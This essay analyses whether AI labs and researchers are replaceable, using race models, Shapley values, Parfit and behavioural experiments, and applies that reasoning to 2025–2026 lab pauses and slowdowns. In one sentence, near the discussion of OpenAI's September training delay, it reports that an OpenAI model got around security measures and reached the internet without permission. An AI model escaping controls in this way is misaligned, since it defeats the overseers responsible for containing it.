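| Christiano's work at OpenAI | Christiano | A few days | Powerful AI |
| Releasing ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks | Powerful AI |
| Releasing ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks | Powerful AI |
| Releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 | OpenAI's earlier plan | 3 to 4 months | A popular chatbot |
| OpenAI's existence | The critic of 2025 | At least a few years | A popular chatbot |

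As with Anthropic's six-week training delay, changing the date of one milestone does not necessarily change the date of a later one by as much. Anyone who blames or excuses OpenAI therefore has to say which milestone they mean.

### A history in which nobody worried about AI

The critic assumes that if these people had held back, the world would have had more time to prepare. Another writer in the same community questioned this by imagining a history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early and influential writers on the dangers of AI, never persuaded anyone. In this history, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. From 2021, cloud companies quietly sell language models as office software, and they rarely train them on people's ratings because it costs too much. In 2025, the best models have been trained with only about as much computing power as GPT-3.5, the model behind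 the first ChatGPT.

Then companies notice that larger models work better. Chips have become cheap and plentiful, so progress is very fast, and by 2027 companies are using models at the level of GPT-6 internally. A year later, the imagined world has mostly caught up with forecasts of rapid progress in the real one, but hardly anyone there has worked on safety.

The author admits that none of this is evidence. The catch-up is abrupt because the author assumes that companies overlook scaling for years and then all act on it at once. If they had noticed it gradually, the delay might have lasted. But the story describes a real possibility that estimates of delay often leave out. A late start may be followed by faster growth, leaving less time for precautions at the end.

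One reader thought that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much more like ours, perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025 and with less attention to the risks. Philosophy students already learned about thinking machines, the chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event, and forecasters were already predicting when computers would overtake people. Yudkowsky helped introduce founders to investors, but many other people were looking for similar deals. The author answered that this treats technology as predetermined. Solar power was technically possible in the 1970s and 1980s, he wrote, but the world neglected it for a couple of decades because it attracted too little excitement and market pressure.

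However, language models had a market before anyone could chat with them. Google built transformers to improve translation and speech recognition, and Pichai credits two early transformer models with some of the biggest improvements in Google's search engine. Google would probably have kept improving such models without OpenAI, but it had much less reason to make them a hundred times larger or to let the public talk to them.

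## How rivals respond when a lab is founded or steps back

People who use the replaceability argument usually imagine history without one lab and assume that the others would take over some of its work but otherwise keep to their existing plans. The formulas for jobs, money and chips relax this assumption a little, because employers and buyers react when a price changes. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, and they watch each other closely, so one may hurry because a competitor is about to launch something, even if wages and chip prices haven't changed. The rival response is the change in what other labs do because one lab enters, releases a model or stops.

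### A race with a fifth lab

Suppose four labs are trying to reach some milestone, such as an AI that can do all of a researcher's work, and each has a 5% chance per year of getting there. If the chances are independent and never change, they add up to a combined rate of 20% a year, and the average wait for the first success is 1/0.20, or 5 years. (This treats the 5% as a continuous rate, as in radioactive decay. If each lab had a single try at the end of each year, the average would be about 5.4 years.)

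If somebody now founds a fifth lab of the same size, using only staff, money and chips that would otherwise have stayed out of AI, the combined rate rises to 25% and the average wait falls to 4 years. If 80% of the new lab's resources come from its rivals instead, the rivals lose a total of 4 percentage points and the new lab adds 5. The rate is then 21% and the average wait 4.76 years, so the founders have brought the milestone forward by less than three months instead of a year.

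Finally, suppose the newcomer also alarms the other four, and each works slightly harder, adding a twentieth of its original 5% chance. That is a quarter of a point per lab, or one point in total:

| Situation | Combined yearly rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs | 20% | 5 years |
| Fifth lab, fully additional | 25% | 4 years |
| Fifth lab, 80% displaced from rivals | 21% | 4.76 years |
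| The same, and each rival 5% faster | 22% | 4.55 years |

The rivals' response nearly doubles the newcomer's effect, from 2.9 months to 5.5. Each of the four rivals reacts only slightly, but their combined reaction is large compared with the newcomer's net addition, which is only a fifth of one lab. Founders who correctly work out that most of their resources came from other labs may therefore still overlook almost half of their effect.

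The same arithmetic applies when a lab closes. With five labs, the average wait is 4 years. If one shuts down and the others take over 80% of its resources, the rate falls from 25% to 24% a year and the milestone comes two months later. If the survivors also relax, each lowering its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, the total delay is about four months. If they instead see a chance to win and speed up by the same amount, the rate returns to 25% and the closure causes no delay.

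These numbers are illustrative. The model also leaves out accumulated progress, so a lab in its tenth year is no closer to the milestone than on its first day. Still, economists have used the same basic set-up since about 1980 to study patent races, including whether an extra competitor makes the other firms try harder.

How rivals respond depends on how they pay for research. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm pays the whole cost up front. An extra rival makes each firm less likely to win, so each spends less, although the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are searching. In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 model, firms pay as they go until one of them wins. An extra rival makes going slowly less attractive, so each firm spends more per year. Frontier labs do some of both. They pay salaries month by month, but Anthropic's huge commitments for computing power look more like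 Loury's up-front cost.

Christopher Harris and John Vickers added in 1987 that competitors try harder as the gap between them narrows. By Amodei's account, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so they may react to each other about as strongly as competitors ever do. A newcomer that starts years behind may provoke little reaction until it catches up.

### If everyone who worried about AI stayed away

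Holden Karnofsky, who had defended Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, was working at Anthropic when he recorded the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in July 2025. He thinks too many players in the AI race don't believe in the risks, and some may not care about them. He therefore rejects the common picture in which every company would like to go slower but is afraid to unless the others do. He expects that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to recruit people who want to work at the frontier.

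Karnofsky then took a more extreme case, in which everyone who considers AI very dangerous refused any involvement with AI companies. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because the remaining players would take the capital and much of the talent. Progress would slow mainly because the field would lose people who work on capabilities only for the sake of safety. All else equal, he would like AI to move more slowly, but he thought this withdrawal would do more harm than good.

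Karnofsky is probably right about the money, since investors have been eager to fund almost any promising lab. The talent is harder to replace, because the people in his example leave the field rather than join a rival, and the most skilled researchers are scarce. He allows for this by saying there would be less talent in total. How slight the slowing would be depends on how many of the best researchers are worried, and he gave no estimate.

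Karnofsky had less to say about competitive pressure. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether the other companies would relax a little if one of perhaps five top players dropped out. Karnofsky replied that progress would slow because fewer people would be working on it, and that this would be most of the effect. That implies rivals would respond only slightly, but he did not explain why. He has a personal interest in the answer, because his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic.

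In 2023 a critic questioned the claim that others would have done the same thing anyway, because it requires too much certainty about what would have happened and ignores indirect effects. For instance, one more key player shows that it is possible to compete, which makes others more likely to invest. The critic also denied that many players were near the frontier at the time. The critic thought that only OpenAI and Anthropic had deployed models of the highest level, and that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have taken longer over each improvement. The critic guessed that in nine months Anthropic had brought powerful AI three to five months closer, mostly by causing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early.

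Karnofsky agreed that a lab at the frontier puts pressure on the others, but thought one lab adds little when there are many, because each already feels plenty of pressure. He also objected that releasing a product some months early does not bring powerful AI closer by the same number of months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, he argued, researchers would have kept building larger models, and the established labs already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came. Politicians would also have noticed AI later, which would have offset some of the benefit of the delay. The critic answered that, if anything, releasing a product early brings powerful AI closer by more than the months gained on the product, because each advance speeds up the next.

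The critic's guess about ChatGPT has held up well. According to the later Reuters account, OpenAI rushed to release it after hearing rumours of Anthropic's chatbot, so Anthropic provoked a response from a rival before releasing anything itself. But Karnofsky's objection about the months still stands. Christiano estimated that the whole ChatGPT release shifted the arrival of powerful AI by only one to four weeks.

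The two may also have been describing different periods. Karnofsky wrote that this kind of acceleration worried him much more in mid-2022 than after ChatGPT, when it seemed that one more lab could add little speed. Before ChatGPT, a new lab could show a hesitant industry what was possible, as OpenAI later showed Google with ChatGPT. Closing that lab in 2025 would not erase what the others had learned, and each of them would still have a close competitor. So even if a lab's departure would change little now, that does not show that its founding changed little.

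### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Within three days Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and Greg Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Altman was back in charge within a week of his dismissal.

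The episode suggests that a board cannot easily slow AI down by destroying its own lab. The directors could dismiss the chief executive but not stop the staff from doing the same work elsewhere. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its models, so the researchers could have continued much of their work there. They would also have moved as a group, which the research on inventors suggests preserves most of what makes a team productive.

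However, nobody had to carry out the threat, so we can't infer a replacement rate of over 90% from the signatures. Signing was an easy way to put pressure on the board, and it also helped protect a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. If OpenAI had collapsed, some employees would have gone to Google or Anthropic, others would have started companies, and everyone would have lost time in the move. Although the company was nearly replaceable that week, the threat worked because the directors could not have hired 700 equally good people to replace its staff.

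A lab that slows down can keep its researchers on the payroll and use its chips for something else, which leaves rivals much less to take over than if it had closed.

### Pausing alone or together

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported the company's two conditions, that the leading labs take part and that they have a credible way to show they have slowed. Anthropic also argued that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less. As Fudan University summarized the argument, that lab would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

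This reasoning combines two claims, that a lab that stops alone will fall behind and that the world gains nothing from its stopping. The first is true even if no rival speeds up, but the second also requires rivals to make up for the work the lab left undone. A joint pause would do more, since if all five labs in the race model stop for a year, the milestone comes a year later. But one lab's closure still delayed it by two months, even when rivals took over 80% of the resources.

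Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. A company that did not intend to slow down could safely make the same offer if it expected the others to refuse. The offer would be more convincing from a company that had already slowed down somewhat on its own.

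In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories included John Schulman, Ilya Sutskever, and OpenAI's Leo Gao, who, according to Axios, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The signatories would like to slow down if others did, which Karnofsky had said was not the situation in AI. But employees don't set company policy, and the most worried were presumably the most likely to sign.

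OpenAI slowed down on its own the next month, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Verification matters because rivals are unlikely to follow a slowdown they can't confirm.

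### Nine hours in September

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Karnofsky had expected rivals to respond differently to news that Anthropic wanted to go slower. But agreeing required nothing of them, and Amodei had proposed that everyone slow down, whereas Karnofsky had imagined Anthropic doing so alone. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know the whole thing was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

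It is also unclear how much Amodei contributed to the agreement. A day earlier, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) had reported that Altman told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs. All the labs knew about the Hugging Face breach, and members of Congress were demanding action with elections less than two months away. Altman might well have made a similar appeal that month even if Amodei had written nothing. The question of whether someone else would have done it anyway therefore applies to credit for restraint as well as blame for building.

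杜 (2026), a commentator at a Chinese business newspaper, suspected in *AI巨头放缓先进模型开发“虚与实”* that the labs had financial reasons to slow down. 杜 noted that the monthly growth of Anthropic's annualised revenue had fallen from 56% in May to under 20% in July, and that huge training runs were bringing ever smaller improvements. A slowdown for the sake of safety saves money and gives investors a flattering explanation for slower growth. On this account, the labs had good reason to slow down regardless of what Amodei wrote, but each needed the others to do the same because a company that slows down alone looks weak. 杜 expected Google, Meta and the Chinese labs to keep investing.

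Investors seem to have been less sure that others would make up for a slowdown by the labs. On the following Monday, semiconductor shares fell in China, Japan and South Korea, which 杜 links to the prospect of slower spending by the labs. If traders had been certain other buyers would take every chip the labs gave up, they would have had little reason to sell. One day of share prices is weak evidence, and it concerns several labs slowing at once, but it counts against a replacement rate of 1.

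The companies cannot simply agree on a common speed. Later that month an antitrust lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. American competition law mostly concerns agreements, so a lab takes less legal risk by slowing down alone and hoping the others follow. Without government help, this may be the main way for labs to slow down together, and it depends entirely on how rivals respond.

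### What six weeks at Anthropic delayed

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance frontier AI to projects that included alignment.

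The AI Futures Project's median estimate of the setback to dangerous capabilities is two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the 42 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, so the other 93 to 95% does not measure only how much rivals would replace.

Anthropic is also only one of several labs. In the race model with five equal labs, if one stops all work for six weeks and rivals replace none of it, the other four-fifths of the effort continues. The milestone then comes only 8.4 days later on average, or 20% of the six weeks. If the lab instead continued some research that made up for 70% of the lost work, the delay would shrink to 2.5 days, still without any help from rivals. If that research made up for only half, the delay would be 4.2 days, and rivals would have to replace about 40% of the remaining missing work to reduce it to 2.5. The AI Futures Project used a far more detailed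 model, but this example shows that a delay of two or three days is compatible with a wide range of replacement rates.

The estimate covers only the pretraining delay, so transferring 100 people probably adds something to it. These employees still work for Anthropic, and no rival can hire them as Microsoft could have hired OpenAI's staff. Anthropic may recruit others, some from other labs, to do their old jobs.

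The delay may have changed less than Amodei suggested. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway, in which case the pause would have delayed nothing. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that the run would otherwise have begun in November, but only people with access to the company's plans can check that. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who could in principle check it.

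Investors did not behave as if the delay would hand the market to competitors. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. They had dipped below their initial price the week before, so the rise may have been partly a recovery. But Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. If so, the disadvantage from a pause this short was too small to frighten shareholders.

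### Whether others would follow a lab that stopped

Amodei has described one way Anthropic's good practices spread to other companies. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is plausible, since labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. He also notes that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and that the White House's later agreement with AI companies recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He does not show that Anthropic's commitment led to the recommendation.

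Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by racing to build superintelligence while trying to raise standards, Anthropic leads others to do both. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade, especially since a lab can also set an example from second place. Amodei accepts the last point but thinks the leader's example has more influence. Mowshowitz also worries a little that if job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, rival companies will get a false idea of how much it matters to people.

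On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz describes proposals for such limits and for shared safety standards, but does not mention a matching delay. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's essay appeared within hours of Amodei's, so it was probably under way before his announcement. Neither the essay nor the September delay is good evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic.

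But a six-week delay to one training run is a weak test. People who want a leading lab to halt expect most of the effect to come from the shock. The short story *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* imagines such a halt, after which the public asks what Amodei has seen. A story can't show how people would react, but its reasoning is sound. A company that gives up its lead and much of its revenue shows that it believes its own warnings, which it cannot do by publishing another essay. Politicians who had dismissed those warnings as advertising might take them seriously, and employees at other labs would have a strong example to cite.

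China is a serious obstacle. Berkowitz saw no comparable change in attitude there in September, and Amodei wrote in his essay that the democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so his plan relies heavily on a deal with China. Neither can point to a case in which a leading lab or country stopped and its rivals had to decide what to do.

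Another commenter under the post by StanislavKrym defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that things have an 80% chance of going well if your lab builds the technology quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. On those odds, stopping alone seems foolish. But the comparison assumes that a lab that stays in the race will win it. If five labs are equally likely to win, staying in raises the overall chance of a good outcome only from 60% to 64%.

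Suppose that if the lab stops, governments and rivals might respond by slowing down, and that a slower race goes well 90% of the time. If they don't respond, the chance of the race going well stays at 60%. Stopping is then the better choice if the chance of a response is above about 13%. If the lab is the favourite, with an even chance of winning, staying in gives a 70% chance of the race going well, and stopping is better only if the chance of a response is above a third.

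Amodei would add that a lab in the race also makes its rivals more careful. If that raises their figure from 60% to 65% for as long as the lab competes, then with five equal labs staying in gives 68%, and stopping does as well only if the chance that rivals change course in response is about 27%. Assuming that rivals will carry on as before sets that chance at zero, which decides the question in favor of staying in.

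## What happens when many people rely on the argument at once

When a lab expects its rivals to carry on regardless, those rivals are also trying to predict what it will do. All of the labs can use the replaceability argument at the same time, and all can be right that stopping alone would change nothing, but the harm still happens in full.

### Two labs with an impact of zero

Suppose two labs publish equally dangerous systems on the same day. Either system alone would let criminals do 100 units of harm, and having both lets them do no more. If either lab had held back, the other's system would still have led to all the harm. Each lab's counterfactual impact is therefore 0, even though together they caused 100 units of harm. The harm is overdetermined, meaning that each lab's release was sufficient to cause it.

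The reverse problem arises when two co-founders are both indispensable. If their company does 100 units of good, each has a counterfactual impact of 100, and the two impacts add up to 200.

Both subtractions are correct. Each one measures what changes if a single party acts differently, and such differences need not add up to the total. The two zeros therefore don't show that the labs did no harm between them. "It would have happened anyway" is true of each lab on its own, but the two together would have prevented 100 units of harm if they had agreed not to publish.

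In practice, no lab knows for certain that another will build the same thing. Suppose each rival has an independent 50% chance of publishing the tool. If a lab with one rival publishes, there is a 50% chance that the tool would otherwise have stayed unpublished. With four rivals, that chance is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and with nine it is 0.2%. As the number of rivals grows, an honest lab's estimate of its own effect shrinks quickly, while the harm becomes more certain.

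### Dividing the total with the Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide what a group produces among its members. List every order in which the members could have joined, note how much each one adds to the total on joining, and average those additions over all the orders. For two members there are only two orders:

| Case | A adds if first | A adds if second | A's Shapley value | A's counterfactual impact |
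|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs, either one sufficient | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Two co-founders, both necessary | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

B's figures are the same, so the shares add up to 100 in both cases. The shares always add up to the total for a group of any size, and members who contribute equally get equal shares.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommended the Shapley value to effective altruists. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but under the Shapley value each gets half the credit. Sempere also imagined ten people who each release a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, when a single release is enough to do 10 million units of damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, but under the Shapley value each is responsible for a million units.

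Sempere also wanted people to use Shapley values to decide what to do. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, and two smaller projects cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both donors fund the large project, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15. If they fund the two small ones, each can claim only 10, but the total good is 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 in the first case and 10 in the second, so choosing the higher value leads them to the better plan.

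However, Alice and Bob end up with the worse plan only if each expects the other to back the large project. If they talk beforehand, they can make one decision about the whole $2,000, and ordinary counterfactual reasoning then leads them to choose the two small projects.

Choosing the option with the lower Shapley value can also lead to more harm. Suppose a lab must choose between publishing the dangerous tool, which a rival will certainly publish either way, and selling a different product that does 40 units of harm and that nobody else would make. The lab's Shapley value is 50 for the tool and 40 for the product, so a lab that wants the smaller share of harm sells the product. The rival still publishes the tool, so the total harm is 140 units instead of 100. A decision should be judged by the change it makes, including any change in what others decide.

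Even to share out blame, somebody must first decide who took part. In one of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a post worth 100 units and three equally qualified applicants with nothing else to do. The organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33, including the two it turns away, because the calculation depends on what people could have contributed. This may be a harmless way to show that a charity has fewer posts than applicants, but in a harmful lab it would blame the two rejected applicants as much as the engineer who worked there.

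The shares also depend on whether a group counts as one participant or several. Sempere describes a charity whose reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated at clinics that an Indian state has already paid for. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that were all necessary. A frontier lab could likewise count as one participant or as a thousand employees, and the choice would greatly change its suppliers' and investors' shares of the blame.

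### Parfit on acts that harm together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shot made a difference, so if each act is judged separately, neither person harmed the victim. Parfit thought this absurd. He held that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. On this view, both labs in the two-lab problem acted wrongly, and neither can excuse itself by saying that its own impact was zero.

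The obvious objection is that this doesn't say who is in the set. Parfit proposed that the people who together do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. The word "smallest" excludes uninvolved bystanders, and the rule gives the right answer for two gunmen or two labs.

The rule that attributes a harm to the smallest group that could have prevented it by acting differently gives too many answers when there are more participants than the harm requires. Suppose the damage comes from a race that needs at least three labs, and five are racing. Any three of them could end the race by stopping together. There are ten such groups, and each lab belongs to six of them. The rule gives no way to determine which group did the harm, and attributing it to all five would abandon the requirement that the group be the smallest.

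Jobs raise a different difficulty, because the substitute usually never acts. An engineer joins a lab, and the runner-up goes to work for a bank. The runner-up would have done the same harm but did none, so it seems wrong to count the two as a group that harmed someone together. It makes more sense to group the engineer with the rest of the lab's staff, because the lab could not have replaced them all if enough of them had refused together. Parfit's account therefore counts more clearly against a workforce than against one employee whose substitute never acted, and that employee's case depends more on complicity.

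### Experiments on the replacement excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that someone else would do it. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students in Bonn, €10 to have healthy mice gassed. They had shown everyone a video of the procedure. In one condition, 124 people each decided alone about one mouse. In the other, 128 people decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. Members who refused got nothing. (A laboratory had bred the mice for research and would have killed them all anyway, so the experiment saved many of them, but the participants learned this only afterwards.)

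A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. It added a version in which the eight members decided in turn and knew what the earlier ones had done. These are the shares who took the money:

| Choice | Alone | Eight at once | Eight in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 or the lives of mice | 46.0% | 58.6% | not run |
| €10 or a donation | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |

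The rise of 12.6 percentage points in the mouse experiment is modest and only just statistically significant. But the effect on the mice was far larger. Every group contained at least one person who took the money, so all the mice in the group condition died, compared with 46% of those whose fate depended on one person.

People who thought they were likely to be decisive were much less willing to kill. Most participants overestimated that chance. In the donation experiment, the true probability of being decisive, which required all seven others to refuse the money, was about 0.2%, and hardly anyone guessed so low. So participants were not exaggerating their powerlessness to make themselves feel better. When they repeated the choice after learning their group's result, the share who took the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it barely changed among people who decided alone.

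The version in which participants took turns most resembles a series of product releases. About a third of participants took the money while the donation was intact, and about 95% took it once somebody had destroyed the donation. Only two of the 30 groups kept their donation.

Other experiments have given mixed results on whether a moral norm can stop people from using the excuse. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) concluded cautiously that their data are consistent with a clear social norm limiting the excuse's effect. Their 2017 working paper of the same title stated more firmly that people did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act, but did where there was no such norm.

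In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman found that a norm against harmful trades did little to prevent them when other traders could make them instead. They set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. When each trader could make only one trade, 16% tried to make trades that brought them tiny gains. This rose to 32% when each could make up to three trades, and to 83% when any trader could serve the whole market, so nobody could prevent a trade by refusing to make it. Yet participants judged trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets.

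Ziegler and colleagues also showed some traders figures from an earlier session in which most people had kept trading, and showed others figures from a session in which nobody had at that point. Those who saw the busy session traded more, so traders' beliefs about others affected their behaviour and were not simply an excuse made up afterwards.

The two sets of findings may be compatible, since a norm could matter more in a simple one-off choice than in a fast market with rivals. Either way, norms do little to restrain people from building AI. Most people agree that it is wrong to cancel a child's vaccine for a few cents, but they don't agree that it is wrong to work at a frontier lab, and many admire those who do.

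Several other differences make it hard to apply the percentages to AI. The participants were anonymous, could not talk to one another, and gave up €10 by refusing, while an AI researcher may give up a career and millions of dollars in shares. The participants could not hope to treat the mice better by taking part, whereas a careful lab hopes to build AI more safely than its rivals. The excuse was also strictly true in the experiments, because once one person had killed the mice, a second killer added no harm. It is less accurate in AI, where one more lab or engineer usually brings the technology forward a little. The experiments are good evidence that decent people use the excuse, but not of how many AI researchers do.

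### How the belief can make itself true

Falk and colleagues also worked out how such a group ends up killing the mice. Suppose eight people each value the lives of the mice at €15. Each of them would refuse €10 if deciding alone. In a group, refusing saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. If the chance of that is p, refusing is worth €15 × p, and taking the money is better when that is less than €10.

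Now suppose everyone thinks that each of the others is 95% likely to refuse. The chance that all seven others refuse is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so refusing is worth €10.50 and all eight refuse. If everyone thinks each of the others is 90% likely to refuse, the chance falls to 48%, refusing is worth only €7.20, and all eight take the money and kill the mice. Each can then say, correctly, that the others would have done it anyway, even though all eight would have saved the mice if they had trusted one another slightly more.

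Some people in real groups would take the money anyway, which lowers everyone else's estimate of the chance that refusing would make a difference and leads a few more to take it. The participants in Bonn seem to have been partway through this process. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of them would have killed eight mice if deciding alone, and that the average person would have needed about €71 to do so. These estimates rest on assumptions about how moral reluctance varies from person to person, but they suggest that the groups destroyed something most members valued at far more than €10.

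Hearing the argument may have a similar effect. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, surveyed 2,414 Germans about choices such as whether to take an €85 flight from Munich to Paris or a €110 train journey with much lower emissions. Some respondents read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take the seat. A random fifth of respondents had one of their choices carried out, as a payment to them or a donation to cut emissions. In the preliminary results, those who had read the excuse chose the more polluting option more often, especially for travel and clothing. They also expected more of the other respondents to choose it and considered it more acceptable. Repeating the argument may therefore raise people's estimates of how likely others are to do the same thing, which the argument depends on.

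*Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) tested whether people who feel powerless turn to the government instead, using a market where a second buyer could purchase whatever the first had declined. Support for a carbon price did not rise. When the revenue went into the general state budget, support was five percentage points lower than with a single buyer, but there was no such drop under two other uses of the money.

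The launches of ChatGPT and Claude look like an example of this. OpenAI reportedly hurried to release ChatGPT because of rumours about a chatbot that Anthropic was holding back, and Anthropic later justified the timing of Claude's release partly by pointing to what others had already released. OpenAI's fear of a rival chatbot thus helped bring one to market, though Anthropic might have released Claude eventually anyway.

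### A German bomb that did not exist

The belief can also be false from the start. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would build one first. By 1942, Germany had given up any serious attempt to build a bomb during the war. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos in early 1944, had reasoned that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He left when he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project.

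Hardly anyone besides Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when its original reason, the fear that Germany would build a bomb first, disappeared. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some colleagues stayed to see whether the theory was right, others because they hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, and a few because they worried about their careers. The project still had its laboratory, money and momentum, and work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

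Rotblat's departure probably did not delay the bomb. If most of the scientists who had joined for the same reason had left with him, they might have delayed it by months, and Japan surrendered only eight months after he left. The project also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build a bomb and, through spies at Los Alamos, some of the means. The Soviets tested a bomb of much the same design in 1949.

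Anyone who relies on what "someone else" would do should be able to name that person, country or company, and should keep checking whether they would still do it. Wartime secrecy made this very hard for the scientists at Los Alamos. A frontier lab can more easily find out whether its rivals are close behind, since they sell their models to the public, but it is much harder to find out what those rivals would do if the lab stopped.

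### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

If Rotblat's colleagues had all thought as he did, he could have inferred something about their decisions from his own decision to leave. Some people conclude that one should choose as if for everyone who reasons the same way. Kantians reach this conclusion by asking whether one could want everybody to act on the same rule. Some of the participants in Bonn may have thought like that, since nearly 18% of those who were certain that someone else would kill the mice still refused the money.

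Another argument for the same conclusion relies on evidence instead of duty. Suppose the two labs from the first example have the same information and reason identically. Either both publish the dangerous tool or neither does, so each is in effect choosing between 100 units of harm and none. If a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that the other reasons as it does, and that the other will otherwise publish, then by this logic holding back lowers expected harm by 10 units. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one lab's choice does not cause the other's. But they would still agree that a lab can learn from its own reasoning what a similar lab is likely to do.

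Karnofsky considered this idea in his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He accepted it for something like littering, where the world would be better off if everyone who thinks as you do acted as you do. He thought AI was different because most of the players, in his view, don't want to slow down, so he saw "very little correlation" between his decision to leave the race and anyone else's. He compared the situation to being surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, where you wouldn't be betraying the tigers by fighting back, because they were never going to cooperate.

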